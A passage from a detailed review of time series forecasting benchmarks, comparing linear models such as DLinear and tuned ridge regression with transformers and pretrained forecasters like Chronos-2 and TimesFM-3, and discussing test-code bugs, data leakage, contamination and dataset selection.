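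Abdelmalak and colleagues also tested six chaotic systems. DLinear was last on five of them, with errors 45% to 118% higher than those of Crossformer, a transformer that applies attention across both time and variates. They conclude that such data require models that combine variates. But a version of Crossformer that treats variates separately achieved at least 86% of the full model's improvement over DLinear on every system. On the Lorenz system, the errors were 0.934 for DLinear, 0.667 for the separate version and 0.643 for the full model. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than combining variates, probably Crossformer's ability to respond differently in different states of the system, which a fixed matrix lacks.

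### Shared and series-specific parameters

Even perfectly tuned models differ in other ways. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the ICML conference, examines several differences that authors often treat as implementation details. One is whether a model uses the same parameters for all series, separate parameters for each, or a mixture. TimeMixer learns some normalisation parameters for each series, while iTransformer shares all its parameters across series. Moretti and colleagues removed the series-specific parameters from TimeMixer and added similar ones to iTransformer. The table gives the errors at 96 steps.

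| Model | Electricity, some separate | Electricity, all shared | Weather, some separate | Weather, all shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.170 |
| TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.180 | 0.164 | 0.178 |

In their usual forms, TimeMixer beats iTransformer on both datasets, with errors of 0.151 against 0.154 and 0.164 against 0.170. But iTransformer wins when both models share all parameters across series, or when both have some parameters specific to each series. A paper that compared only the usual forms would attribute TimeMixer's advantage to its design rather than to a few parameters per series.

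Separate parameters do not always help. On Traffic they raised the error of a simple transformer from 0.392 to 0.417. This is plausible, since every series there measures the same kind of thing, and sharing parameters lets the model learn from all 862 sensors. The Weather series measure different quantities, so they have less in common. A linear model fitted separately to each Weather series had an error of 0.144, the lowest of the ten models in that comparison, against 0.174 for one shared matrix. Li and colleagues had found nearly the same improvement in 2023. A model with separate parameters also can't forecast a new series until someone fits parameters for it.

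Another hidden difference is that the original iTransformer uses calendar inputs, while PatchTST and DLinear do not. On the Traffic dataset, removing these inputs from iTransformer raised its error from 0.409 to 0.444, and adding them to PatchTST lowered its error from 0.383 to 0.355.

With the same inputs and tuning, several simple networks came close to the published designs. On Electricity, a plain feed-forward network and a plain transformer both had an error of 0.129, against 0.125 for PatchTST and 0.140 for DLinear. On Traffic the differences were larger: 0.407 for DLinear, 0.376 for the feed-forward network, 0.362 for the plain transformer and 0.345 for PatchTST. A linear model therefore misses something on Traffic, but a feed-forward network without attention achieves about half of PatchTST's advantage over DLinear. The team also replaced iTransformer's attention across variates,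 the feature that gives the model its name, with a feed-forward layer. The error stayed about the same on three datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on solar power data.

Moretti and colleagues propose that every new model come with a forecasting model card, a short form that states:

- the length of the input window, how the model handles missing values, and whether it can forecast series it was not trained on
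- which parameters the series share
- how the model scales the data, and what calendar or other outside inputs it uses
- how it processes time and relations between series, and how the cost grows with each

Such a card would have made most of the mismatches in this dispute easy to see, including DLinear's 48-hour and 96-step windows. But it has no field for how many settings the team tried for each model or which data it used to choose among them, so a reader could not use it to spot the best-of-40 problem.

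### Tuned ridge regression

By 2026 researchers had spent years tuning transformers for these benchmarks and much less time on linear models. Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, tried to find out how far tuning alone could take a linear model. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to ordinary least squares:

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

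A larger λ shrinks the weights, which limits how closely they can fit noise. The formula gives the weights directly, so each trial takes little computation. The team searched over λ, the window, the normalisation method and ways of adding artificial training data. The resulting models beat transformers and other neural networks on six of eight standard benchmarks, and beat earlier linear models in most cases.

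The best settings differed between datasets and even between series in the same dataset. The team fitted a power law to the best window as a function of the horizon, and its exponent ranged from 0.46 on ETTm2 to −0.19 on Exchange-Rate and Traffic, so doubling the horizon lengthens the best window by about 38% on ETTm2 and shortens it by about 12% on the other two. Normalising by the most recent part of the window instead of the whole nearly always helped.

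The errors attributed to these models, which are consistent with a 96-step horizon, are 0.141 on Weather, 0.130 on Electricity and 0.379 on Traffic. PatchTST's published errors with a 512-step window are 0.149, 0.129 and 0.360. The linear model is ahead on Weather, about level on Electricity and behind on Traffic, which agrees well with Moretti and colleagues' results. On Exchange-Rate, its error is 0.081, the same as repeating the last value gives.

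Huang and colleagues show that the linear baselines in most earlier papers could have performed much better. Whether linear models also outperform transformers on these six benchmarks depends on how thoroughly the transformers have been tuned. Some of the choices that helped ridge regression, such as normalising by recent values and choosing a window for each series, could help a transformer too.

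## Audits of the test code and the datasets

Equal tuning makes a comparison fair only if the test is sound. Researchers who read the shared test code found a scoring bug that many projects had copied from Informer, and others found that some models had learned from values they should not have seen. The datasets have problems too, because most suit some kinds of model much better than others.

### The discarded test windows

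The ETTh1 test period has 2,880 hours. With a horizon of 720 steps, a forecast can start at 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161 different hours, so a model's score should be its average error over 2,161 windows. The test code processes these windows in batches, and Informer's code used a setting called "drop last", which discards the final batch if it is incomplete. This discards 17 windows when the batch size is 32, and 113 windows, about 5% of the test, when it is 128.

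The setting does little harm in training, where the windows come in random order and each pass leaves out different ones. In testing, the windows come in chronological order, so the code always discards the latest ones. At a batch size of 128, this excludes the last 113 hours of the test period from the score.

This is a scoring error, not leakage, because no model learns from test data as a result. But two models run with different batch sizes are scored on slightly different test data, so changing the batch size can change a model's score even if its forecasts stay the same.

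Luke Darlow of the University of Edinburgh noticed the bug, and the team behind FITS, the frequency-based linear model, published a warning and a fix with its code. The team found the same setting in the code for Autoformer, FEDformer, DLinear and PatchTST. TimesNet and iTransformer had escaped it because they test one window at a time. The TFB forecasting benchmark documented the bug as well, according to Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*

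The FITS team fixed the setting and re-ran several models from their official code. The table gives mean squared errors on ETTh1.

| Horizon | DLinear, published | DLinear, re-run | FEDformer, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.375 | 0.384 | 0.375 |
| 192 | 0.405 | 0.443 | 0.427 |
| 336 | 0.439 | 0.446 | 0.459 |
| 720 | 0.472 | 0.504 | 0.484 |

In the 2022 scores, DLinear beat FEDformer on this dataset at all four horizons, but in the re-runs it lost at three of them. Results on the larger datasets hardly changed. At 96 steps, DLinear still had the lower error, with 0.140 against FEDformer's 0.188 on Electricity and 0.413 against 0.573 on Traffic.

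The bug probably explains only part of the change on ETTh1. If DLinear ran with 32 windows per batch, the original test at 720 steps left out only 17 windows. Adding them back would raise the score from 0.472 to 0.504 only if their average error was about 4.5, nearly ten times that of the others. This is implausible because each shares at least 703 of its 720 hours with the last window counted. The rest of the change must come from retraining the model. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, also re-ran DLinear and got 0.523.

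The discrepancy is even larger for SparseTSF, a linear model with fewer than 1,000 parameters. Its original error on ETTh2 at 720 steps, before the fix, was 0.307, while Saqur and colleagues got 0.383. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a very similar linear map, scored it on every window and also got 0.383, so the original figure looks much too low. But the usual batch sizes (powers of two) discard at most 113 windows at this horizon, and those windows would need an average error of 1.76 to account for the gap, so something else probably changed too.

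Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the code of 16 projects in September 2026. Five still discarded the last batch by default: FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. RLinear's code did too, but it was last updated before the bug was reported. xPatch's developers keep the setting on purpose, to match published baselines, and point users to separate results without it. None of the five is a transformer, but the audit concentrated on small models, so it can't show which side of the dispute has been more careful.

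The bug can help any model, transformer or linear, whose batch size happens to discard windows that the model forecasts badly. PatchTST's error on ETTh2 at 720 steps rose from 0.379 as published to 0.391 in the FITS team's re-run, while on Traffic at 96 steps it fell from 0.367 to 0.366. The main danger is in comparisons that use copied scores, because a new model tested on every window can look worse than an old one whose score leaves out the hardest windows.

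Ait Yahia and colleagues also found that papers report inconsistent parameter counts for small models, though small size is the main advantage claimed for them. The reported size of FITS on Electricity ranges from 462 to 133,600 parameters, a factor of 289, and the different forecast horizons explain less than a factor of two. Some papers count a complex number as one parameter and others as two, and some may count a separate set of weights for each variate. The discrepancies go in both directions. Even with the highest plausible counts, these models are at least 75 times smaller than the transformers.

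### Learning from values not yet observed

Leakage occurs in some tests of test-time adaptation, which keeps adjusting a model after deployment as new observations arrive. Nobody can fully check a 24-hour forecast made at midnight until the next midnight. But some online forecasting tests let the model learn from the whole window one hour after the forecast, when 23 of the 24 hourly values would still be unknown in real use.

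The next forecast, made at 1 a.m., covers 23 of the same 24 hours. A model that has just learned from the midnight window has therefore been trained on nearly all the values it has to predict.

Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, measured the effect by running simple adapters under both rules. One adapter corrects each forecast by a running average of recent errors. On ETTh2, its error was 83% higher under the correct rule than under the leaky one when it adjusted DLinear, and 110% higher when it adjusted PatchTST. Under the leaky rule, three adapters for DLinear beat a forecast that repeats the last value, but none did under the correct rule, which made them wait for the data. On ETTm1, the difference was 6% to 8% for two adapters and 76% for one that quickly discounts older data.

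The leak thus favours adaptive models over fixed ones, especially the adaptive models that react fastest to the latest errors. It inflated the adapters' results on both a linear model and a transformer, so it has no obvious bearing on which of the two is better.

Fentazi and colleagues also tested four published adaptation methods, TAFAS, COSA, PETSA and DynaTTA, but only under the correct rule. The 110% figure is therefore not evidence about these four, and some of their developers had already corrected for the leak. All four adjusted a trained PatchTST and lowered its error on ETTm1. DynaTTA reduced it from 1.524 to 0.617, while PETSA's gain was tiny and statistically significant in only one of three runs. On the other four datasets, the largest significant improvement was 0.5%. On Electricity, all four methods made the forecasts worse, PETSA by 39%.

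Blending PatchTST's forecasts with those of a linear forecaster that learns alongside it gave an error of 0.562 on ETTm1, lower than any of the four. Fentazi and colleagues had some interest in this kind of result because they were promoting their own simple adapter. But the blended forecaster was another team's idea, and Fentazi and colleagues report that their own adapter made ETTh2 forecasts worse when the data arrived late.

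The way the underlying model had been trained mattered more than any adaptation. On Electricity, PatchTST's error without adaptation was 119.6 with the team's training settings and 4.76 with the published ones. (The team trained on only 25% of each series, so these errors are not comparable with the usual benchmark scores.)

### Contamination of pretrained forecasters

Pretrained forecasters learn from large collections of public data, so it is hard to find a dataset that is new to all of them. *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the training and test data of 22 such models. It found no sign of direct leakage within any individual study, so each team seems to have kept its own training and test data apart. The problem arises in comparisons between models, because one model's training set is often another's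 test set. Only 6% of the 401 datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the 22 models.

Comparing dataset names is not enough to avoid this. The Electricity dataset, for example, is also called "ECL" and "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014". The solar power data used to train Chronos, a pretrained forecaster from Amazon, cover every US state at intervals of five minutes and one hour. GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for pretrained forecasters, tests on solar data from a different repository, which cover only Alabama at four intervals, some of which overlap with those in the Chronos data. Two teams that built later models left this test out as a precaution, and one noted how hard it was to verify whether the data were the same. Different datasets can also be mistaken for the same one. Two repositories each contain a 2015 ride-hailing dataset and cite the same source, but one has Uber's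 rides and the other Lyft's.

Meyer and colleagues collected some evidence on how much contamination helps. In one comparison, three of the test sets had been in some models' training data. On those three, the contaminated models led, and the best clean models' errors seem to have been 47% to 184% higher. On the other datasets, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

The GIFT-Eval team compared two versions of Moirai, another pretrained forecaster: a new one trained on none of the test data, and an older one whose training data included 0.1% of it. The older version's average percentage error was lower by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. Its advantage was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest, which fits the idea that large models memorise more.

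The effect is less certain than these averages suggest. The two versions had different training collections, so the leaked data may not explain the whole gap. On a dataset of taxi trips, the contaminated version did worse at medium horizons in all three sizes. Because of a copying error in Meyer and colleagues' table, six pairs of results for one traffic dataset repeat those of another. Leaving out the repeats barely changes the averages, but the remaining evidence comes from only four collections of test series, and one result (an error of 49% against 169%) has a large influence.

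A model can also benefit from training data that contains none of the test values. Stock markets fell together in early 2020, so data from the crash in London and Tokyo can help a model forecast New York. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and had it forecast the American S&P 500 index for 2020. In one version, the data for the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other it continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the version with the later data had an average absolute error of 190, compared with 217 for the other, and did better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two were level.

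Meyer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on public transport in Madrid, where the effect was larger. A model trained on bus, road and train journeys had to forecast metro journeys. Its error was 439 when the training data stopped at the start of the test period and 248 when they continued through it. This is close to a worst case, because nearly all the training series were closely related to the target. Nobody has measured how much this overlap in time matters for a large pretrained model.

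Contamination favours pretrained forecasters over models trained from scratch on one dataset, such as DLinear and PatchTST. In the Moirai experiment it also favoured large models over small ones. A pretrained model may have been trained on the test portion of an old public dataset, so its lead over a DLinear model trained only on the earlier portion is hard to interpret. The statistician Rob Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, similarly advises organisations to test models on their own data because public leaderboards are becoming less reliable.

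General language models may have read a benchmark's values as text, which would give them another unfair advantage. *Recall Residualisation* asked five leading language models to recall the values of four public benchmarks. The models' signals had correlated with the true values by as much as 0.93, but subtracting what the models could recall left no correlation above 0.17. Dedicated time series models did about as well as a simple regression on the previous value, so they did not seem to benefit from this kind of recall.

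Meyer and colleagues want benchmarks to use data that no model can have trained on and that comes from after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. The 50 fresh datasets in *It's TIME* meet the first condition for now. *TS-Arena* meets both because it collects forecasts before the values exist.

### Periodic datasets

A test without bugs or leakage can still measure the wrong thing. Saqur and colleagues argue that the nine long-term benchmarks mostly reward models for continuing a stable cycle. The datasets come from different fields but include few of the sudden breaks, drifting relationships and changes in volatility that make real forecasting hard.

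Saqur and colleagues ran plain autoregression, a method from the 1950s that predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. It matched or beat most of the neural networks in their table. But they copied many of the networks' scores from other papers, and some of those scores are poor. Their figure for PatchTST on ETTh1 at 96 steps is 0.460, which looks like a result from a short look-back window. This is the weak-baseline problem again, but here it puts the transformers at a disadvantage. The FITS team re-ran PatchTST with the test code fixed, which gives a fairer comparison.

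| Dataset | Autoregression, 96 | PatchTST, 96 | Autoregression, 720 | PatchTST, 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.422 | 0.456 |
| ETTh2 | 0.269 | 0.274 | 0.394 | 0.391 |
| ETTm1 | 0.299 | 0.292 | 0.426 | 0.419 |
| ETTm2 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.367 | 0.368 |

Over all four horizons, autoregression had the lower error in ten of 16 cases and tied in one. So the claim holds, at least on the ETT datasets, though the two methods perform about equally well. The result also casts doubt on Zeng and colleagues' suspicion that older methods had done worse because they made iterated forecasts. Autoregression normally makes iterated forecasts too, and if Saqur and colleagues ran it that way, iteration did little harm here. The older methods may instead have been badly set up.

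Ait Yahia and colleagues tested more directly how much of a linear model's accuracy a daily cycle can explain. They fitted a linear map that predicts each hour of the day only from the same hour on the previous 30 days, after subtracting the window's mean. For a horizon of 720 hours, this map has 900 weights, while an ordinary linear map has 518,400. On ETTh1, the small map had an error of 0.426 and the full one 0.434. On Electricity and Traffic, the small map's error was within 1.5% of the full one's. The cycle matters less on Weather, where predicting each time of day only from the same time on earlier days raised the error by 9%, and Exchange-Rate has no stable cycle.

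Periodic data favour linear models over transformers, because a fixed matrix can continue a regular cycle. Zeng and colleagues used the same nine datasets, so this weakens their 2022 result as a general claim about transformers. It also makes small gains by new transformers hard to interpret, because the gains may only reflect a better fit to the noise in one test period.

### Exchange rates over two years

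Exchange-Rate has the opposite problem, since its past values say almost nothing about its future ones. *Time series benchmarks are broken* (2024) sets the yen–dollar rate beside an artificial random walk, and the two are hard to tell apart. In a random walk each day's change is independent of everything before it, so the best forecast is the last value. If the daily changes have variance σ², that forecast has an expected squared error of σ² after one day and Tσ² after T days. Averaged over the whole horizon, this is

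σ²(T + 1)/2

The error should therefore roughly double between horizons of 96 and 192 days. The published error for repeating the last value does so, rising from 0.081 to 0.167.

The test period also has only about 1,500 days, enough for two separate 720-day windows. The benchmark averages over hundreds of windows, but they overlap so much that they mostly repeat the same two stretches of history. DLinear's lead over the last-value forecast at the 720-day horizon could therefore easily be luck.

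This dataset favours any model that predicts little change, which helped the linear models against the transformers in 2022. A good score on it reflects small predicted changes rather than forecasting skill. A comparison hides this if it omits the last-value forecast, as the papers on Autoformer and iTransformer both do.

Other tasks differ from real use in less obvious ways. Most European electricity trades in an auction around noon for the whole of the next day, so a trader needs one forecast a day, made about 12 hours before the period it covers. In the benchmark, models make a new forecast every hour, starting from the next hour. This gives them fresher data than a trader would have and favours models that rely on the latest values.

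### Choosing datasets and what to score

If different models do well on different datasets, a team can make its own model look good by choosing which datasets to test it on. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 methods on 13 datasets and then looked for favourable subsets. With four datasets, which the paper describes as a typical number, six of the 13 methods could come first and ten could reach the top three. Seven methods could come first with three datasets, and four could come first with six.

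These figures are an upper limit because they count a method if it ranks first on even one of several hundred possible subsets. They show what a determined team could do, not what teams usually do. But a team can get much the same result without being dishonest, by developing a model on four datasets and changing it until it wins on all four.

Cherry-picking helps methods with erratic results the most, and in this study those were mainly neural networks. Informer's rank ranged from near the top to near the bottom, and a selection of as many as five datasets could make it look like the best method. Exponential smoothing, a classical method, tied with the neural network NHITS for the best median rank and was more consistent. The study doesn't show whether newer transformers are equally erratic, because Informer was the only transformer among the 13 methods. It also didn't include DLinear. A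 single dataset can also dominate an average, as the re-runs with equal tuning showed.

Even on the same data, the choice of what to score can reverse a ranking. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested up to 25 methods on monthly sales at their own company, an online marketplace for technical repair work. The company's existing method takes the figure from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth. For total sales, it ranked second of 19 methods and none was significantly better, but for 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25 and 19 were significantly better.

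The two tests differed slightly in their methods and dates, so Islam and Mohammed repeated them with the same 19 methods and the same dates. The existing method still fell from second to 17th. It fell because rises and falls in customers' spending largely cancel out in the total, which changes by about 7% in a typical month, while a typical customer's spending changes by 32%. Splitting the customers into just five groups dropped the method from second to 14th. Islam and Mohammed found the same pattern in public sales data from the retailer Walmart, where a similar method came first for the total and last for individual series.

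Scoring totals therefore favours simple seasonal methods, and scoring individual series favours models that learn from many series at once. Two neural networks trained on all the customers came first and second in the individual ranking, followed by the pretrained forecasters TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0. The test used short, irregular sales records, whereas the main dispute concerns long hourly series, and it did not include DLinear. But the choice between scoring totals and individual series also arises in the main dispute. The Electricity benchmark scores forecasts for 321 customers separately, while a grid operator may need only their total, which is smoother and probably easier for a simple model to forecast.

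## Pretrained forecasters and tests on unseen data

The transformers that lost to linear models in 2022 were trained from scratch on one dataset at a time. Since about 2024, the leading forecasting transformers have been pretrained. A company trains one network on millions of series, and users apply it to their own data without further training. These models lead the broad benchmarks of 2026, and most beat the seasonal naive forecast on data from after their release. Few published comparisons include a well-tuned linear model, so the size of their lead over one is much less clear.

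### How Chronos-2 makes a forecast

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's pretrained forecaster, a transformer with 120 million parameters. Like PatchTST, the model rescales each series and cuts it into patches. Its input also includes patches for the future, which contain any inputs the user already knows, such as holidays or planned promotions, and zeros in place of unknown values.

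The attention layers then alternate between time attention, which compares the patches within one series, and group attention, which compares related series, such as electricity load and temperature, at the same point in time. The last layer produces the whole forecast in one pass, up to 1,024 steps ahead from up to 8,192 past steps.

For each future step the model predicts several quantiles instead of a single value. The outcome should fall below the 0.9 quantile nine times out of ten. If q is the forecast for quantile level τ and x is the outcome, the training loss is

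τ(x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − x) if it is below

At τ = 0.9, an outcome 10 above the forecast gives a loss of 9, and an outcome 10 below it gives a loss of 1. Training therefore raises the forecast until about one outcome in ten exceeds it.

None of the weights are specific to one dataset, so the network must infer the period, the noise level and the links between series from the input window. A single matrix shared by all series can't do this. The theorem that favours linear regression over attention doesn't apply here, because it assumes every series follows the same rule.

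Amazon trained Chronos-2 partly on artificial data. The company generated series from trends, cycles and simple statistical processes, then linked them, for example by making one series follow another after a delay. Turning off group attention, which lets the model use information from related series, lowered its skill score on one benchmark by 4.1 percentage points, so the model does gain something from that information.

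### Scores relative to the seasonal naive forecast

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, assembled 23 datasets with 144,000 series from fields such as energy, sales, health care and cloud computing. Different sampling intervals and horizons turn these into 97 tasks, and the last tenth of each dataset is the test period. For each task, the benchmark divides the model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast. It then takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios:

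relative MASE = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₉₇)^(1/97)

In a geometric mean, a ratio of 0.5 on one task and 2 on another cancel out. One very bad result also raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. If a model has a ratio of 0.67 on 96 tasks and 100 on a 97th, the ordinary mean is 1.69 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

Another benchmark, fev-bench, has 100 tasks, 68 of which involve several related series. Its skill score is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. The figures below measure error with a scaled version of the quantile loss.

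In September 2026, The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) listed Google's TimesFM-3 first on both benchmarks. On 15 October, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) announced a family of models that had overtaken TimesFM-3. The technical report *Timestral* (2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (millions) | GIFT-Eval, relative MASE | fev-bench, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
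| Timestral, largest | Mistral | 209 | 0.658 | 50.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 331 | 0.667 | 48.7% |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | IBM | 385 | 0.685 | not listed |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 256 | 0.687 | 46.7% |
| Toto 2.0, largest | Datadog | 2,450 | 0.696 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 83 | 0.697 | 45.5% |
| Timestral, smallest | Mistral | 5 | 0.705 | 46.2% |

TimesFM-3's error is a third below that of the seasonal naive forecast, and Timestral's is another 1.4% lower. That 1.4% margin is small and comes from a comparison by Timestral's own developers. TimesFM-3 has some outside support from *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which sorted series into eight groups by their structure and ranked TimesFM-3 first on at least five of them in every set of tests.

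Beating the seasonal naive forecast by a third is less impressive than it sounds, because that forecast copies the noise in a single past value. On a fixed daily cycle with independent noise, its expected squared error is twice that of the best possible forecast. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected absolute error is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, so even the best possible forecast would have a relative MASE of 1/√2, or 0.71. A linear map that averages the same hour over the past fourteen days would score 0.73.

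On such data, nearly all of the possible improvement on last season's value comes from averaging. Real series also have trends and shifts in level, which give a good model more room to improve and make plain averaging riskier. But a score of 0.667 doesn't show how much a model does beyond filtering out noise. The table would need to include a strong linear model to show that.

### Comparisons with fitted models

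Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 on fev-bench with methods fitted to each task, including exponential smoothing, automatically chosen autoregressive models, combinations of statistical methods, decision trees and several neural networks. Measured by quantile loss, the best of the fitted models was the Temporal Fusion Transformer, whose skill was 15.1 points below Chronos-2's. Chronos-2's skill on the September leaderboard was 47.3%, so a gap of that size means its error was about 22% lower than the Temporal Fusion Transformer's. Measured by MASE, the best of them was CatBoost, which uses decision trees and was 11.8 points behind Chronos-2.

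The margins are large, but the comparison doesn't include a linear regression with a long look-back window. It does include autoregressive models, which are linear, but each one learns from a single series, whereas DLinear fits one matrix to all the series in a dataset.

*Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, supplies a better linear baseline for GIFT-Eval. A carefully tuned ordinary linear regression beat iTransformer, many other neural networks and the pretrained model Chronos Base. The paper argues that the usual baselines, seasonal naive and DLinear, are too easy to beat.

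That result doesn't show that linear regression matches today's best models. Chronos Base is a first-generation Chronos model from 2024, and Amazon has since released Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2. If the regression had beaten the strongest pretrained models of 2025, the paper would surely have reported it. The regression probably ranked in the middle of the field then, and would rank lower now. Even so, part of the one-third lead over the seasonal naive forecast would disappear in a comparison with tuned regression, and it would be useful to know how much.

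Some GIFT-Eval datasets are also only partly unseen for Chronos-2. According to *Chronos-2* (2025), Amazon's first report on the model, the training data include earlier portions of these datasets but none of the test periods. This gives Chronos-2 an advantage over a model that was not trained on those datasets, but not over DLinear or PatchTST, which train on the same earlier portions.

### Simple patterns that pretrained models miss

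Averages over many tasks can hide odd failures. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, Toto and Salesforce's Moirai on SimpleTimeBench, a collection they built of artificial series from 28 basic processes such as straight lines, sine waves and random walks. Chronos-2 forecast many of the series well, but all three models stayed too close to the historical mean and underestimated exponential growth, which a linear rule with a single weight can continue exactly.

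The models also made little use of leading indicators. In one test, they received a second series that was a shifted copy of the target, so it contained the target's future values. On a random walk, where the target's own past doesn't help, adding this series only reduced Chronos-2's error relative to a simple baseline from 1.02 to 0.98.

A similar weakness appeared on real data. Changes in the water level of the Delaware River take about 14 hours to travel between two gauges 100 miles apart. Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained a DLinear with 840 parameters on this task for a few minutes.

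| Task | DLinear, target only | DLinear, with indicator | Chronos-2, target only | Chronos-2, with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | 8.82 | 6.69 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| Nvidia share price | 11.29 | 4.29 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

The figures are MASE values. Without the indicator, Chronos-2 was better on both tasks. On the river task, DLinear matched Chronos-2 once it had data from the second gauge. In the Nvidia task, the indicator was the future share price itself, which no real forecaster has, so that result is weaker evidence even though it looks more dramatic.

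The comparison favours DLinear in one respect, because it trained on these datasets and Chronos-2 did not. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 on artificial series with leading indicators, its errors fell by 17% to 24%, so the network can learn to use such indicators. Fine-tuning on all 28 processes together helped much less. They suspect a limit in the architecture, though they acknowledge that longer training might help.

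The training data may also contribute to these weaknesses. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) estimates that almost half of the training datasets it inspected follow cycles such as day and night or the working week, which leaves fewer examples of other patterns. SimpleTimeBench's published tests don't cover the newest models, TimesFM-3 and Timestral, which may have fewer of these weaknesses.

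### From the M-competitions to registered forecasts

Forecasting researchers have long run competitions in which entrants submit forecasts without seeing the outcomes. The best known are the M-competitions, named after their organiser, Spyros Makridakis. In M3, whose results appeared in 2000, simple statistical methods did well on 3,003 series. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series, and the winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. For M5, in 2020, entrants forecast Walmart's sales, and gradient-boosted trees did well. These are collections of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

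Hiding a competition's outcomes prevents entrants from choosing a model by its test score, but only until the outcomes are published. The outcomes that M4's organisers withheld are now public, so anyone can train a model on them, and M4 is now one of the datasets in GIFT-Eval.

A forecast made before the outcome exists gives stronger evidence than a test on past data. The developer can't have trained the model on the outcome, or tried many versions and published the one that happened to fit it. Data from related series in the same period can't leak into training either, because those values don't exist yet.

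*TS-Arena* applies this rule to electricity data from Europe and North America. It runs 14 challenges a day with 186 series of prices, consumption and generation. One challenge covers German electricity load at 15-minute intervals. Each model receives the latest 1,000 values of every series at 08:00 UTC and must submit its forecast for the next day by 08:14, before the next value appears. The platform rejects late entries and computes the errors once the day is over.

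The team produced the published results for 2025 retrospectively, so they are weaker evidence than this procedure would give. It used the settings each model's developers recommended and tested each model only on periods after its release. This still rules out most contamination, because a model can't have been trained on data from after its release.

The results list 1,488 rounds for Chronos-2, more than the release rule seems to allow. With 14 challenges a day, it could have entered at most 1,064 rounds between its release on 17 October and the end of the year. Some of its forecasts may therefore cover days shortly before the release, which would matter only if its training data ran that late.

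| Model | Rounds | Rating | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 0.682 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1,902 | 1240 | 0.747 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base size | 5,090 | 1214 | 0.723 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |
| Average of past seasons | 5,101 | 866 | 1.086 |
| VisionTS++, large | 2,422 | 797 | 1.101 |

The rating works like a chess rating and rises when a model beats others in the same round. On the usual chess scale, Chronos-2 should beat the seasonal naive forecast in about 89% of their shared rounds but TiRex in only 53%, and the uncertainty intervals of the top models overlap. The average errors are harder to compare because the models entered at different times of year. But Chronos-Bolt and the seasonal naive forecast took part in nearly the same rounds, and Chronos-Bolt's average error was 26% lower.

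This is good evidence that pretrained forecasters can beat the seasonal naive forecast on later data. Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee it, since both versions of VisionTS++, which adapts an image model to forecasting, did worse than that baseline.

The results are much weaker evidence about linear models. According to TS-Arena's *Models*, the only baselines are four fixed rules: the last value, the last season's value and two kinds of average. Averaging past seasons did worse than copying the latest one, so these series are not just a steady cycle plus noise. A fixed average therefore can't stand in for a fitted linear model. Linear models did well in 2022 on electricity data with daily and weekly cycles. Running a tuned regression in the same challenges would be a fair test of whether that result still holds.

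As a different safeguard, the TIME benchmark uses datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 of them from sources such as government sites and industrial partners. They removed faulty and unpredictable series, chose forecast horizons that make sense for each application, and tested 12 pretrained models on the resulting 98 tasks. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex performed best, and newer versions of models consistently beat their predecessors.

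Qiao and colleagues conclude that the recent progress is real and not just a better fit to old benchmarks. The argument is convincing for these three models because they all came out before TIME. Timestral scored 0.626 on TIME, slightly better than its 0.658 on GIFT-Eval, but it came out months after TIME, so its developers could have used the benchmark to choose between versions.

TIME has the same gap as TS-Arena, since it compares the 12 models only with each other and with the seasonal naive forecast. On series with weak seasonality, most models scored about 0.7. Predicting a constant mean would score 0.71 on pure noise, so those scores may reflect little more than forecasts that stay near the mean. Qiao and colleagues also saw the models produce nearly flat forecasts for highly variable series. One forecast by TimesFM-2.5 had a good MASE of 0.662 but missed every distinct spike.

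### Hyndman's doubts and the developers' case

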